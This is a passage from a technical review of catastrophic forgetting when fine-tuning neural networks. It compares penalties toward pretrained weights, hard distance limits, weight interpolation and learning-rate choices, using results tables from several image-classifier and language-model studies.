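|---|---|---|---|
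| Llama-3.1-8B | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means that models with a larger KL divergence forgot less. Each correlation comes from only six models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. The study therefore doesn't confirm the relationship, but it is too small to refute it. Training on biomedical text also caused less forgetting overall, so there was less of it for KL divergence to predict.

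Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. Evolution strategies use no gradients. At each step they create 30 versions of the model by adding different random noise to all the weights, test each version, and move the weights toward the noise that worked best. Both methods taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an arithmetic puzzle about equally well. The model's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning stayed level under GRPO. Under evolution strategies, that accuracy eventually fell by about 10% from its best level, and it kept falling after performance on the puzzle had stopped improving.

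KL divergence tracked forgetting under evolution strategies. Under GRPO, it was not related to the number of steps or to accuracy on the older test, partly because there was almost no forgetting to predict and the runs included a weak KL penalty. But the GRPO models also kept their accuracy over a broader range of KL values, which is hard to reconcile with a single curve relating KL divergence to forgetting for all methods. Abdi and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a less reliable indicator for comparing the two methods, but they tested only one model on one older ability.

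In this comparison, Euclidean distance did differ between the methods. After 500 steps, it was about a thousand times larger under evolution strategies. Random noise pushes the weights in every direction, including many that hardly affect the output, so the difference in behavior may be much smaller than the difference in distance.

The broader claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting has held up in some settings and failed in others. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms it on several tasks. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a general-knowledge task, its performance on other tasks fell by 38.5 points with SFT and did not fall with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases, so *Retaining by Doing* attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the model's current answers. It also reports that the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting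 did not always hold.

In one of their experiments, SFT on answers that the starting model had generated still caused severe forgetting. This is hard to reconcile with a theory based on the training data's closeness to the starting model, since such answers should be close to that model's own distribution. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch largely solved the problem. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample makes the model too confident in those answers, which would raise forward KL even though the sample came from the starting model.

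*CFA* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text forgot severely when trained with reinforcement learning without a penalty. Trained on medical and puzzle tasks, Qwen3-VL-4B lost 25 to 39 points on its worst-affected older benchmark. On a navigation task the same model lost almost nothing, but a smaller version lost 40.5 points and a larger one lost between 15 and 23. These figures are all for the worst-affected benchmark, so they are larger than the average losses. Some theoretical work now assumes the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting rather than testing it. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), for example, uses this assumption to prove that a form of self-training causes extra forgetting.

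These studies and the runs of Joshi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that Euclidean distance predicts forgetting within one kind of training. KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting better in the largest comparison, but an R² of 0.96 on a small image classifier does not carry over to language models in general.

### What a limit on steps bounds

The number of steps and the learning rate directly limit the Euclidean distance from the pretrained weights w0. Adam also limits how far each weight can move, so these two settings also limit the L1 distance and the spectral norm of the weight change.

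The limit on behavior is much looser. If no log-probability on some set of inputs can change by more than G nats per unit of Euclidean distance, the KL divergence on those inputs cannot exceed G times the distance. But the most sensitive direction determines G, and nobody knows its value for a large model. For small moves, the KL divergence is at most half the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix F times the squared distance. If F has an eigenvalue of 100 in the most sensitive direction and 0.01 in another, a move of length 0.1 can produce a KL divergence of up to 0.5 nats, but the same move in the less sensitive direction produces 10,000 times less.

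Early stopping can reduce the distance from the pretrained weights by more than it reduces the change in behavior. In linear regression with constant noise, the Fisher information on the fine-tuning inputs is proportional to the curvature λ, so gradient descent moves fastest in the directions that change the outputs most. If the weights have the same distance to cover in two directions, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, then by t = 5 they have moved 70% as far as they would with unlimited training, but the KL divergence on the fine-tuning inputs has reached 98% of its final value. If Adam moved the weights evenly in both directions, covering half the distance would produce a quarter of the final KL divergence.

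Older abilities depend on a different Fisher matrix, computed on inputs that are not in the fine-tuning loss. Whatever its length, a run can by chance move the weights along that matrix's most sensitive directions or avoid them. A developer who wants to limit the change in behavior can instead measure it during training by comparing the current model's outputs with the pretrained model's. In the image classifiers that Benjamin and colleagues studied, a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the distance between outputs to within a few percent. Because the evidence on new-task inputs is mixed, those examples should include some from the abilities the developer wants to keep.

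## Experiments comparing explicit penalties with ordinary fine-tuning

Most experiments that compare explicit penalties with ordinary fine-tuning use image classifiers. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, who proposed the L2-SP penalty, set out to test whether it adds anything to the restraint early stopping already provides.

### The L2-SP experiments

They used ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers. They pretrained it on either ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs of objects, or Places 365, a collection of scenes. A new task has its own categories, so they replaced the last layer with a new one that started from random weights. That layer has no pretrained values to return to, so the full penalty has two parts:

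(α/2) · ‖w_shared − w0‖² + (β/2) · ‖w_new‖²

The first part pulls the shared layers toward w0, and the second pulls the new layer toward zero. Another version gives each shared weight its own stiffness:

(α/2) · Σ F_j · (w_j − w0_j)² + (β/2) · ‖w_new‖²

F_j is the diagonal Fisher value of weight j, estimated on the pretraining images. Scaling each weight's penalty by its Fisher value comes from elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017 for networks that learn several tasks in sequence. The penalty strongly discourages changes to weights that have a large effect on the old task's outputs and leaves the others nearly free to change. For small changes in the weights, it approximates the KL divergence from the pretrained model on the old task's images. According to Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, elastic weight consolidation had prevented forgetting, but ordinary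 gradient descent had learned new tasks better.

Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on the new task in percent, followed by the change in accuracy on the pretraining task in percentage points.

| New task | Weight decay toward zero | L2-SP | L2-SP with Fisher values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors (67 kinds of scene) | 79.6 (−24.1) | 84.2 (−5.3) | 84.0 (−4.9) |
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 81.4 (−14.1) | 85.1 (−4.7) | 85.1 (−4.2) |
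| Caltech 256, 30 images per category | 81.5 (−15.4) | 83.5 (−4.2) | 83.3 (−3.6) |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per category | 85.3 (−16.9) | 86.4 (−3.6) | 86.0 (−3.2) |

L2-SP improved accuracy on every new task and prevented most of the forgetting. On Caltech 256, it helped more when there were fewer images. Using the Fisher values reduced forgetting by only another 0.4 to 0.6 points and did not improve accuracy on the new tasks, so Li, Grandvalet and Davoine recommended the simpler penalty. Freezing the first layers also improved on weight decay, but no number of frozen layers did as well as L2-SP.

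The penalty did not replace starting from the pretrained weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine report that when Grachten and Chacón used the same penalty in 2017 but started from random weights, the results resembled those of training from scratch. The starting point would not matter if the problem were convex and the penalized training had converged.

### How early was the stopping?

These experiments are a weak test of early stopping because every run lasted 9,000 steps. With batches of 64, that is about 107 passes through the MIT Indoors training images and 48 through Stanford Dogs, whereas language models usually get two to five. The learning rate started at 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the task, and fell to a tenth of that after 6,000 steps. For an initial rate of 0.01, the learning rate summed over the run gives a stopping time of 63, before counting the acceleration from momentum.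 By the 1/t match, stopping at that time restrains the weights no more than a penalty of about 0.016 would, while Li, Grandvalet and Davoine tried penalty strengths up to 1. They tuned the penalties by cross-validation but didn't report a tuned stopping time in the main experiments or the supplement.

The baseline also used weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero and can itself cause forgetting. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that adding such a penalty during fine-tuning made an image-reconstruction network forget more. The network was training on only part of each image, and letting the rest deteriorate was probably the easiest way to shrink the weights. Part of the 24.1-point loss on Places 365 may therefore come from weight decay rather than from the lack of a pull toward w0.

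Li and Zhang (2021) used a fairer baseline in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*. They compared L2-SP with penalty-free, early-stopped fine-tuning on seven image tasks with ResNet-101, and tuned the penalty strength on held-out images. L2-SP averaged 84.1% and early stopping 81.9%. They do not specify the stopping rule, so it is unclear how well they tuned it.

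### New tasks unlike the old one

L2-SP's advantage varied widely across these tasks. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*, had already found that penalties toward w0 do not necessarily help when the new images are unlike the pretraining images. They repeated the 2018 comparison with four more tasks and ran the same search over training settings for both methods.

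The next table combines their results with those of Li and Zhang. The second column gives the best effective learning rate for fine-tuning without L2-SP. The effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by one minus the momentum, so with a momentum of 0.9 it is ten times the learning rate. The last two columns give the accuracy that L2-SP added, in percentage points.

| New task | Best effective learning rate | Gain over weight decay toward zero | Gain over early stopping |
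|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 0.001 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Caltech 256 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| MIT Indoors | 0.01 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Birds | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Flowers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cars | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Aircraft | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The tasks that favor a low learning rate are generally those most like ImageNet. L2-SP clearly beat early stopping on the first three tasks, which Li, Grandvalet and Davoine chose in 2018, but made almost no difference on the last three. The search by Li, Chaudhari and colleagues also selected a penalty 100 times weaker for cars and flowers than for dogs and indoor scenes.

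The gain on Stanford Dogs may be weak evidence about learning a new task, because the dataset's images come from ImageNet. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020) left it out of *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* because the pretrained network might already have seen the test images. If it had, staying close to w0 would help by preserving what the network had learned from those images.

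Li, Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that L2-SP may work partly by changing the effective learning rate. ResNets contain batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant leaves its output unchanged. A step of a given length has more effect when the weights are small. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which raises the effective rate, while L2-SP keeps their size steadier. On tasks that need a low rate, this difference alone could give L2-SP an advantage, and lowering the learning rate might work as well.

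Some of their results support this. In a wider search with longer training, larger batches and a newer version of the network, fine-tuning with ordinary weight decay reached 9.8% error on Stanford Dogs, compared with 13.9% for L2-SP in the repeated experiment. The two setups differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but the choice of training settings evidently mattered more than the choice of penalty. On the same task, the L2-SP penalty term grew sharply after a few steps and then leveled off, which led them to doubt that closeness to w0 explained the method's success.

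Searching over learning rates at a fixed number of steps has much the same effect as varying the stopping time, although the learning rate also affects the noise in training. The repeated experiment therefore comes close to comparing a tuned stopping time with a tuned penalty strength. L2-SP kept an advantage of 2.9 points on dogs, 1.2 on indoor scenes, and at most about half a point elsewhere.

### Hard limits on distance

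A penalty discourages distance from w0 but sets no maximum. Gouk and colleagues set one with projection, which checks after every step whether a layer has moved further than a limit γ and, if so, scales the move back:

W ← W0 + (W − W0) / max(1, ‖W − W0‖/γ)

For example, if a layer has moved 5 units from its pretrained weights and the limit is 2, projection multiplies the move by 0.4. Training then continues, unlike with early stopping, so the weights can still move within the limit or along its edge to fit the data better.

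In simple convex problems, every penalty strength has a matching hard limit on distance from the pretrained weights that gives the same solution. Gouk and colleagues note that this holds only if training continues until the penalized loss stops changing, whereas people usually stop when accuracy levels off. In their runs with a penalty, accuracy leveled off while the gradient stayed about as large as before. The weights had therefore not yet settled under the penalty, as expected from the formula for stopping a penalized run early.

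They also replaced Euclidean distance with the maximum absolute row sum of the change in a layer's weight matrix. Each row of the matrix holds the weights into one unit. If fine-tuning changes one row by (0.3, −0.4) and another by (0.1, 0.1), the row sums are 0.7 and 0.2, and the distance is the larger of the two, 0.7. If the layer's inputs lie between −1 and 1, these changes can't shift any unit's output, before any nonlinearity, by more than 0.7.

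This choice is based on a bound on the gap between training error and error on new images, which gets looser as the layers' allowed distance from w0 grows. For convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position in an image, the bound also gets looser as image resolution rises if distance is Euclidean, but not if it is measured with row sums.

The accuracies below are for ResNet-101, and the averages are calculated from the results on the seven tasks.

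| Restraint | Aircraft | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 71.4 |
| L2-SP penalty | 60.2 | 77.1 |
| Row-sum penalty | 58.5 | 73.7 |
| Euclidean limit | 69.6 | 79.8 |
| Row-sum limit | 72.0 | 80.9 |

Hard limits did better than penalties with both distance measures. The row sum worked better than the other measure as a limit but worse as a penalty, so these results only partly support the theoretical argument for it.

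The unrestrained baseline was also surprisingly poor. On aircraft, Li and Zhang reached 74.0% with early stopping alone, beating the best restrained model in the table, even though Gouk and colleagues trained their final models on more images. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues reached 87.7% (reported as an error of 12.3%) with a well-tuned learning rate. Differences in image processing or network version may explain some of the gap, but better training settings could probably have produced much of the limits' gain. Li and Zhang also did not find that limits beat penalties. In their experiments, the L2-SP penalty averaged 84.1% and the Euclidean limit 83.6%.

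### Layer-wise limits and wrong labels

Li and Zhang observed that the last layers of a network move much further during fine-tuning than the first ones, so a single limit for all layers restrained only the last layers. They instead set the limit for the i-th of the network's four blocks to D·γ^(i−1), where D is the first block's limit and γ is a growth factor above 1. With D = 1 and γ = 2, the limits would be 1, 2, 4 and 8.

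The method combines a limit on the distance from the pretrained weights with label correction. After a few epochs, if the network gives more than 90% probability to a category other than the labeled one, the method changes the label. It also gives less weight to examples with a high loss. The first corrections it proposed were right about 60% of the time, and this share fell as training continued. Limiting the distance made the corrections more accurate.

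To test robustness, Li and Zhang gave some of the MIT Indoors training images wrong labels and fine-tuned ResNet-18, a smaller network:

| Wrong labels | Early stopping | Euclidean limit | Layer-wise limits and relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 65.0 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| 40%, random | 57.5 | 62.7 | 68.1 |
| 60%, random | 44.6 | 51.2 | 57.6 |
| 80%, random | 27.1 | 30.2 | 34.1 |
| 25%, from another network | 67.5 | 68.9 | 70.1 |

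In the last row, the labels are another network's predictions, so the mistakes follow a pattern, as they do in weak-to-strong training. The Euclidean limit gained only 1.4 points there, compared with 4.4 points when 20% of the labels were random. This fits the theory of learning from wrong labels, in which staying near the starting point removes random mistakes much better than mistakes that follow a pattern.

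The benefit also depended on the task and the model. With 40% random labels, the Euclidean limit gained 2.0 points on birds and 1.0 on flowers. But on indoor scenes, a vision transformer trained on 80% random labels reached 63.0% with layer-wise limits and 32.1% with early stopping. If the stopping point was well chosen, early stopping was far from equivalent to limiting distance in this case.

### Selective decay

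Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that L2-SP fails because it pulls on every layer at every step. A strong penalty then prevents the model from learning the new task, and a weak one does little. Their alternative, selective projection decay, pulls a layer back only if

−g · (w − w0) < 0

where g is the layer's current gradient. The condition means that a plain gradient step would itself move the layer back toward w0. Adam's momentum may still be carrying the layer outward, and the method counters that. Layers whose gradient steps keep leading away from w0 move freely.

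The size of the pull depends on how much the layer's distance has just grown. If the distance rises from 1.00 to 1.02, a strength of 1 returns it to 1.00 and a strength of 2 returns it to 0.98.

Tian and colleagues tested this on CLIP, the model that relates images to text. They fine-tuned it to recognize objects in clip art and tested it on the same objects in other styles, such as photographs and paintings. They tried 12 strengths for each method, including zero, and two of the resulting models ended at the same distance from w0:

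| Method | Distance from w0 | Clip art | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 0.59 | 79.9% | 41.3% |
| L2-SP, strength 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| Selective decay, strength 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7% | 45.3% |

L2-SP cut the distance from the pretrained weights by 42% without improving accuracy on the other styles, and no penalty strength raised that accuracy by even half a point. Selective decay ended at the same distance but raised it by 4 points. The comparison shows that a smaller distance was not enough to improve accuracy and that it mattered which layers stayed close, although Tian and colleagues emphasize that smaller distances went with better accuracy under selective decay.

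A weaker restraint again worked better on a task that CLIP was poorly prepared for. When the training images were quick line drawings, accuracy on new drawings was 68.7% without a restraint, 66.8% with selective decay and 62.2% with L2-SP.

### Interpolating after training

A model can also return partway to its pretrained weights after fine-tuning. WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, mixes the two sets of weights:

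w = w0 + a · (w_fine-tuned − w0)

With a = 0.5, the result is halfway between them. One fine-tuning run produces a range of models, and choosing among them requires no further training.

In the quadratic model, interpolating between the pretrained weights and those of a fully converged run covers the same fraction a of the distance in every direction, steep or flat, unlike early stopping or L2-SP. A penalty with the same effect would need strength λ(1 − a)/a in a direction with curvature λ. It would therefore be strongest in steep directions, where the penalty implied by early stopping is weakest.

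Tian and colleagues compared these methods by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. They tested the models on ImageNet and four variants of it: newly collected photographs, unusually difficult photographs, artistic renditions and sketches. The averages here are calculated from the individual scores because two of the paper's averages do not match those scores.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four variants |
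|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 67.7 | 48.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.7 | 46.0 |
| L2-SP | 83.4 | 46.1 |
| Selective decay | 84.2 | 50.1 |
| Interpolation (WiSE-FT) | 80.9 | 55.8 |
| Selective decay, then interpolation | 81.7 | 56.5 |

Interpolation lowered the score on ImageNet by 2.8 points but raised it by almost 10 on the variants. The interpolated model did better on the variants than either of the models it combined.

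Interpolation does not work for every model. Tian and colleagues also fine-tuned PaliGemma, a three-billion-weight model that handles images and text, to answer questions about pictures. Interpolation lowered its accuracy on the main test from 86.3% to 71.4% and did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all nine other test sets, six of which were variants of the main one. The pretrained PaliGemma was weaker than the fine-tuned model on all of these tests, whereas the pretrained CLIP was better than its fine-tuned version on the difficult photographs and the artistic renditions. Moving back toward w0 seems to help mainly where the pretrained model has abilities that the fine-tuned model has lost.

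### Penalties on language models

LoRA's added weights contribute nothing at the start of training, so ordinary weight decay on them already pulls the model toward w0. Tian and colleagues made this decay selective, which raised LLaMA-7B's average score on eight tests of common-sense reasoning from 74.7% to 77.8%, and LLaMA-13B's from 80.5% to 82.2%. They took the scores for ordinary decay from an earlier paper instead of repeating those runs, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gains.

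A penalty can also make a language model learn new tasks less well. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) reports that L1 regularization, which penalizes absolute values rather than squares, lowered Llama3-8B's average performance on eight new tasks by 5.99%. A pruning method designed to reduce forgetting scored 0.814 on those tasks, compared with 0.816 for ordinary fine-tuning.

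Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied what a penalty toward w0 preserves. They trained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules earlier in a sequence only after orders of magnitude more steps.

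The penalty did not slow the first change, but it delayed or prevented the second. Weight decay toward zero could instead make the models lose the deleted rules sooner. Such decay takes about 1/(learning rate × decay strength) steps to move the weights substantially. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a strength of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps, so it should have little effect in a short run.

These results also limit what stopping time can predict. Luo and colleagues found that the time until the first change was inversely proportional to the learning rate, as expected if successive updates pointed the same way. The time until the second change was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, which suggests that it came from accumulated noise in the batches. Suppose one run has a tenth of the learning rate of another and ten times as many steps. Their stopping times are equal, so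 the first change should be equally advanced in both, but the slower run is only a tenth as far toward the second change as the faster one. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate and tested the penalties separately, and did not tune stopping time and penalty strength against each other.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) likewise finds that low learning rates in fine-tuning implicitly restrain the model, which preserves its pretrained features and abilities. It also links longer pretraining to more forgetting, because longer pretraining leaves the model at a point where the loss curves more steeply. The same limit on distance from the pretrained weights may therefore protect some models less than others.

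Instead of penalizing changes to a language model's weights, developers can also keep training it on some of the old data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting, both in base models and in models already trained to follow instructions. A developer without access to that data can have the model generate text that approximates it. This method directly restrains the model's predictions on old text and lets the weights change in any way that doesn't worsen those predictions.

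## Forgetting measured over the course of fine-tuning

Forgetting grows as fine-tuning continues. Both early and later experiments suggest that stopping early reduces it only by giving up some improvement on the new task. Later experiments also show that other choices, above all the learning rate, change how much a model forgets for the same improvement, whereas early measurements suggested that forgetting depended almost entirely on how much the model had learned.

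### A formula for forgetting

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on OpenOrca, a collection of questions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on a set of news articles newer than the model. Each run lasted 260 steps with batches of 32. The runs used LoRA at six sizes, with about 20 million to 640 million trainable weights.

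To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski ran the fine-tuned model on Wikipedia text and computed its average loss in predicting the tokens that the original model would have predicted. Such changes may not show up in test scores. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, because the model lost some correct answers but gained others. It gave the same answer as before on just 67.2% of the questions.

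The fitted formula is

forgetting = C − k · [ (a/P)^α + (b/N)^β ]^ρ

where P is the number of trained weights and N the number of steps. For OpenOrca, C ≈ 0.986, k ≈ 0.00347, a ≈ 388,000, b ≈ 23.6, α ≈ 0.0351, β ≈ 0.1468 and ρ ≈ 7.69. With 20 million trained weights, this gives 0.71 after 50 steps, 0.80 after 100 and 0.86 after 200. The measure starts above zero because the original model is not certain of its own predictions. Forgetting slows down as training goes on, so stopping at step 100 instead of step 200 avoids less of it than stopping at step 50 instead of step 100. The number of trained weights matters less than one might expect. Training 32 times as many for 260 steps adds only about 0.04. The formula doesn't apply to the start of training, because Kalajdzievski left out the first 50 steps when fitting it.

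Forgetting also followed a simpler, roughly linear relationship with the fine-tuning loss. On OpenOrca, forgetting was about 2.05 minus 1.73 times the loss, so lowering the loss by 0.1 raised forgetting by about 0.17, regardless of the number of steps or trained weights. This line accounted for 94.5% of the variation, and a similar one accounted for 97.4% on the news articles. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither early stopping nor training fewer weights could avoid forgetting at a given level of performance on the new data.

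That conclusion covers only the factors the experiment varied, which did not include the learning rate. The line also fit poorly when Kalajdzievski added runs that used other ways of fine-tuning, such as training only the top three layers. It then explained only 19% of the variation, while the formula with P and N explained 87%. Two models with the same fine-tuning loss could therefore differ in how much they had forgotten.

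*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) studies runs that train all the weights. As *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) restates the resulting law, the loss on pretraining text rises by

A · D^β / M^α + E

where D is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning data, M is the number of weights in the model, and the other symbols are fitted constants. More fine-tuning data means more forgetting, and a larger model forgets less. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a finding by Yun Luo and colleagues that forgetting gets worse as models grow. Kalajdzievski suggested an explanation for such findings, which is that larger models forget more mainly because they learn the new data better.

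### Comparing runs that learned equally well

A run that stops at step zero forgets nothing but also learns nothing, so a test of whether a method reduces forgetting must compare runs that perform equally well on the new task. Researchers either train every model to the same loss, pick runs with nearly equal accuracy, or plot all the runs and compare the best tradeoffs. Suppose run A gains 10 points on the new task and loses 2 on older ones, run B gains 12 and loses 9, and run C gains 9 and loses 5. A is better than C on both counts, but the choice between A and B depends on how much the older abilities matter. A better method produces runs that gain more and lose less than A or B.

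Large losses are still common in published comparisons. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered scores on general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. Joshi and colleagues show how much such a figure can depend on training settings. They repeated experiments in which SFT had caused severe forgetting, then changed only the learning rate and batch size. All runs lasted two epochs. The last column, calculated from their settings, gives the stopping time (learning rate times steps) relative to the original run.

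| Model and new task | Learning rate, batch size | Gain on new task | Change in older abilities | Relative stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 0.00005, 128 | 9.3 | −33.0 | 1 |
| | 0.00001, 16 | 12.1 | +0.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | 0.00005, 128 | 22.6 | −25.9 | 1 |
| | 0.000005, 32 | 18.2 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 0.0001, 128 | 4.3 | −24.0 | 1 |
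| | 0.00002, 16 | 6.2 | −2.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | 0.0001, 128 | 26.3 | −20.8 | 1 |
| | 0.00002, 16 | 24.6 | −3.9 | 1.6 |

In the general-knowledge experiments, the gentler settings were better on both counts. In three of the four comparisons, the model that forgot less took eight times as many steps at a fifth of the learning rate. This gave it a longer stopping time, so a short stopping time can't be why it forgot less.

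Fine-tuning settings gentle enough to limit forgetting can also limit how much a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 7.3 points on bar exam questions when its loss on older abilities was capped at either 2 or 3 points. With the setting that produced the largest net gain, it gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. With self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers with guidance from a copy that has seen the correct answer, it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4.

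The size of the drop also depended on the kind of test. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tasks that require a free-form response, such as writing code or following instructions, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. The model may therefore have kept some knowledge that it became worse at expressing, though Joshi and colleagues did not test the same knowledge in both formats.

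Checking older abilities need not take many tests. Joshi and colleagues used the chemistry task to choose three of their nine categories of older ability: general knowledge, math and refusal of harmful requests. On the other two tasks, using these three alone led them to select the same settings as using all nine. A developer could track a few such scores during training along with the held-out loss on the new task.

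### Why a high learning rate costs more

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* compares learning rates at equal training loss. The researchers fine-tuned four language models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. They trained each model at several constant rates until it overfitted. At any given training loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

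The internal features also changed more at higher rates when models were compared at equal training loss. The researchers measured this change as the average angle between the main directions in which the models' activations varied before and after fine-tuning. Most of the difference between rates appeared early in training, when the loss was still similar for all of them.

They explain this by looking at individual steps. Within a step, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the step's size, while each further increase in size reduced the loss by a smaller amount. Suppose a step of size s lowers the loss by s − s²/2. A step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.095, and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. The larger step changes the features ten times as much but lowers the loss only about five times as much. A model trained with large steps has therefore changed more by the time it reaches a given loss.

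These comparisons use training loss, and models with the same training loss may not do equally well on new examples of the task. Joshi and colleagues partly address this limitation by measuring performance on test questions.

### Many small steps or a few large ones

Two runs with the same stopping time do not generally forget the same amount. The gentler runs in the table above show this, although they also used smaller batches. *Forgetting in Language Models* isolates the effect of the learning rate in a much smaller model, with six million weights. The researchers pretrained it on English to a fixed loss, then fine-tuned it on Spanish at different rates, ending each run at the same Spanish loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but only up to a point.

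Once the learning rate was low enough, halving it brought no further benefit and doubled the number of steps needed, so the stopping time stayed the same. This is expected when training is close to gradient flow, because many small steps then lead to nearly the same model as fewer, somewhat larger ones. At higher rates, the larger steps cause additional forgetting that the stopping time does not reflect.

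A developer who wants less forgetting can therefore lower the learning rate and train for more steps, until doing so no longer helps. Shortening a run at a high learning rate works less well, because much of the forgetting happens early. The disadvantage of a lower rate is longer training, since a tenfold reduction requires about ten times as many steps.

### Learning rates adapted to the loss

If early steps do the most damage, a schedule could make only those steps small. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derive such a schedule from a limit on how much one step can raise the loss on an older task:

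increase ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of new examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. In the proof, the gradient is proportional to the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct ones. Pinsker's inequality limits this gap to a multiple of √L, so a step of plain gradient descent moves the weights by at most a multiple of η√L. If the network is smooth enough, its predictions on older tasks cannot change much faster than its weights.

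FINCH sets the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the loss, estimated with a running average, and caps the rate. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the rate quadruples, unless it reaches the cap. With this scaling, the first term of the bound on forgetting at each step stays constant, so the bound on total forgetting grows in proportion to the number of steps.

In one experiment, Prashant and colleagues taught models facts about invented authors and tested them on general knowledge, common sense and instruction following. The table gives accuracy on questions about the authors and the average change on four older benchmarks.

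| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: older benchmarks | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT at a low fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Penalty toward w0 | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Interpolation toward w0 | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |
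| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Among the methods that taught the facts about equally well, FINCH caused far less forgetting than the others. Over two models and three tasks, its score drops on older benchmarks totaled 3.9 points, compared with 61.9 for ordinary SFT. It also reduced the drop in Qwen3-4B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 13.9 points to 2.6.

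The size of the advantage is less certain. Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for the other methods by performance on the new task alone, which can favor needlessly harsh training. That may be why interpolation caused more forgetting than ordinary SFT, even though it moves the weights back toward their pretrained values. The runs with low learning rates are hard to compare because they learned much less. Joshi and colleagues got good results from low learning rates on other tasks, but learning invented facts may require larger changes to the model.

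The theory also fits the experiments poorly because it assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW. AdamW's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so a high loss does not by itself make them longer. FINCH may work mainly because it keeps the learning rate low while the model is changing fastest.

### Models that have trained for longer

How much a model forgets also depends on its pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of the billion-weight model OLMo-1B. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it trained on more text. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, however, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks.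 It was no better than the fine-tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues did not see this decline in a seven-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.
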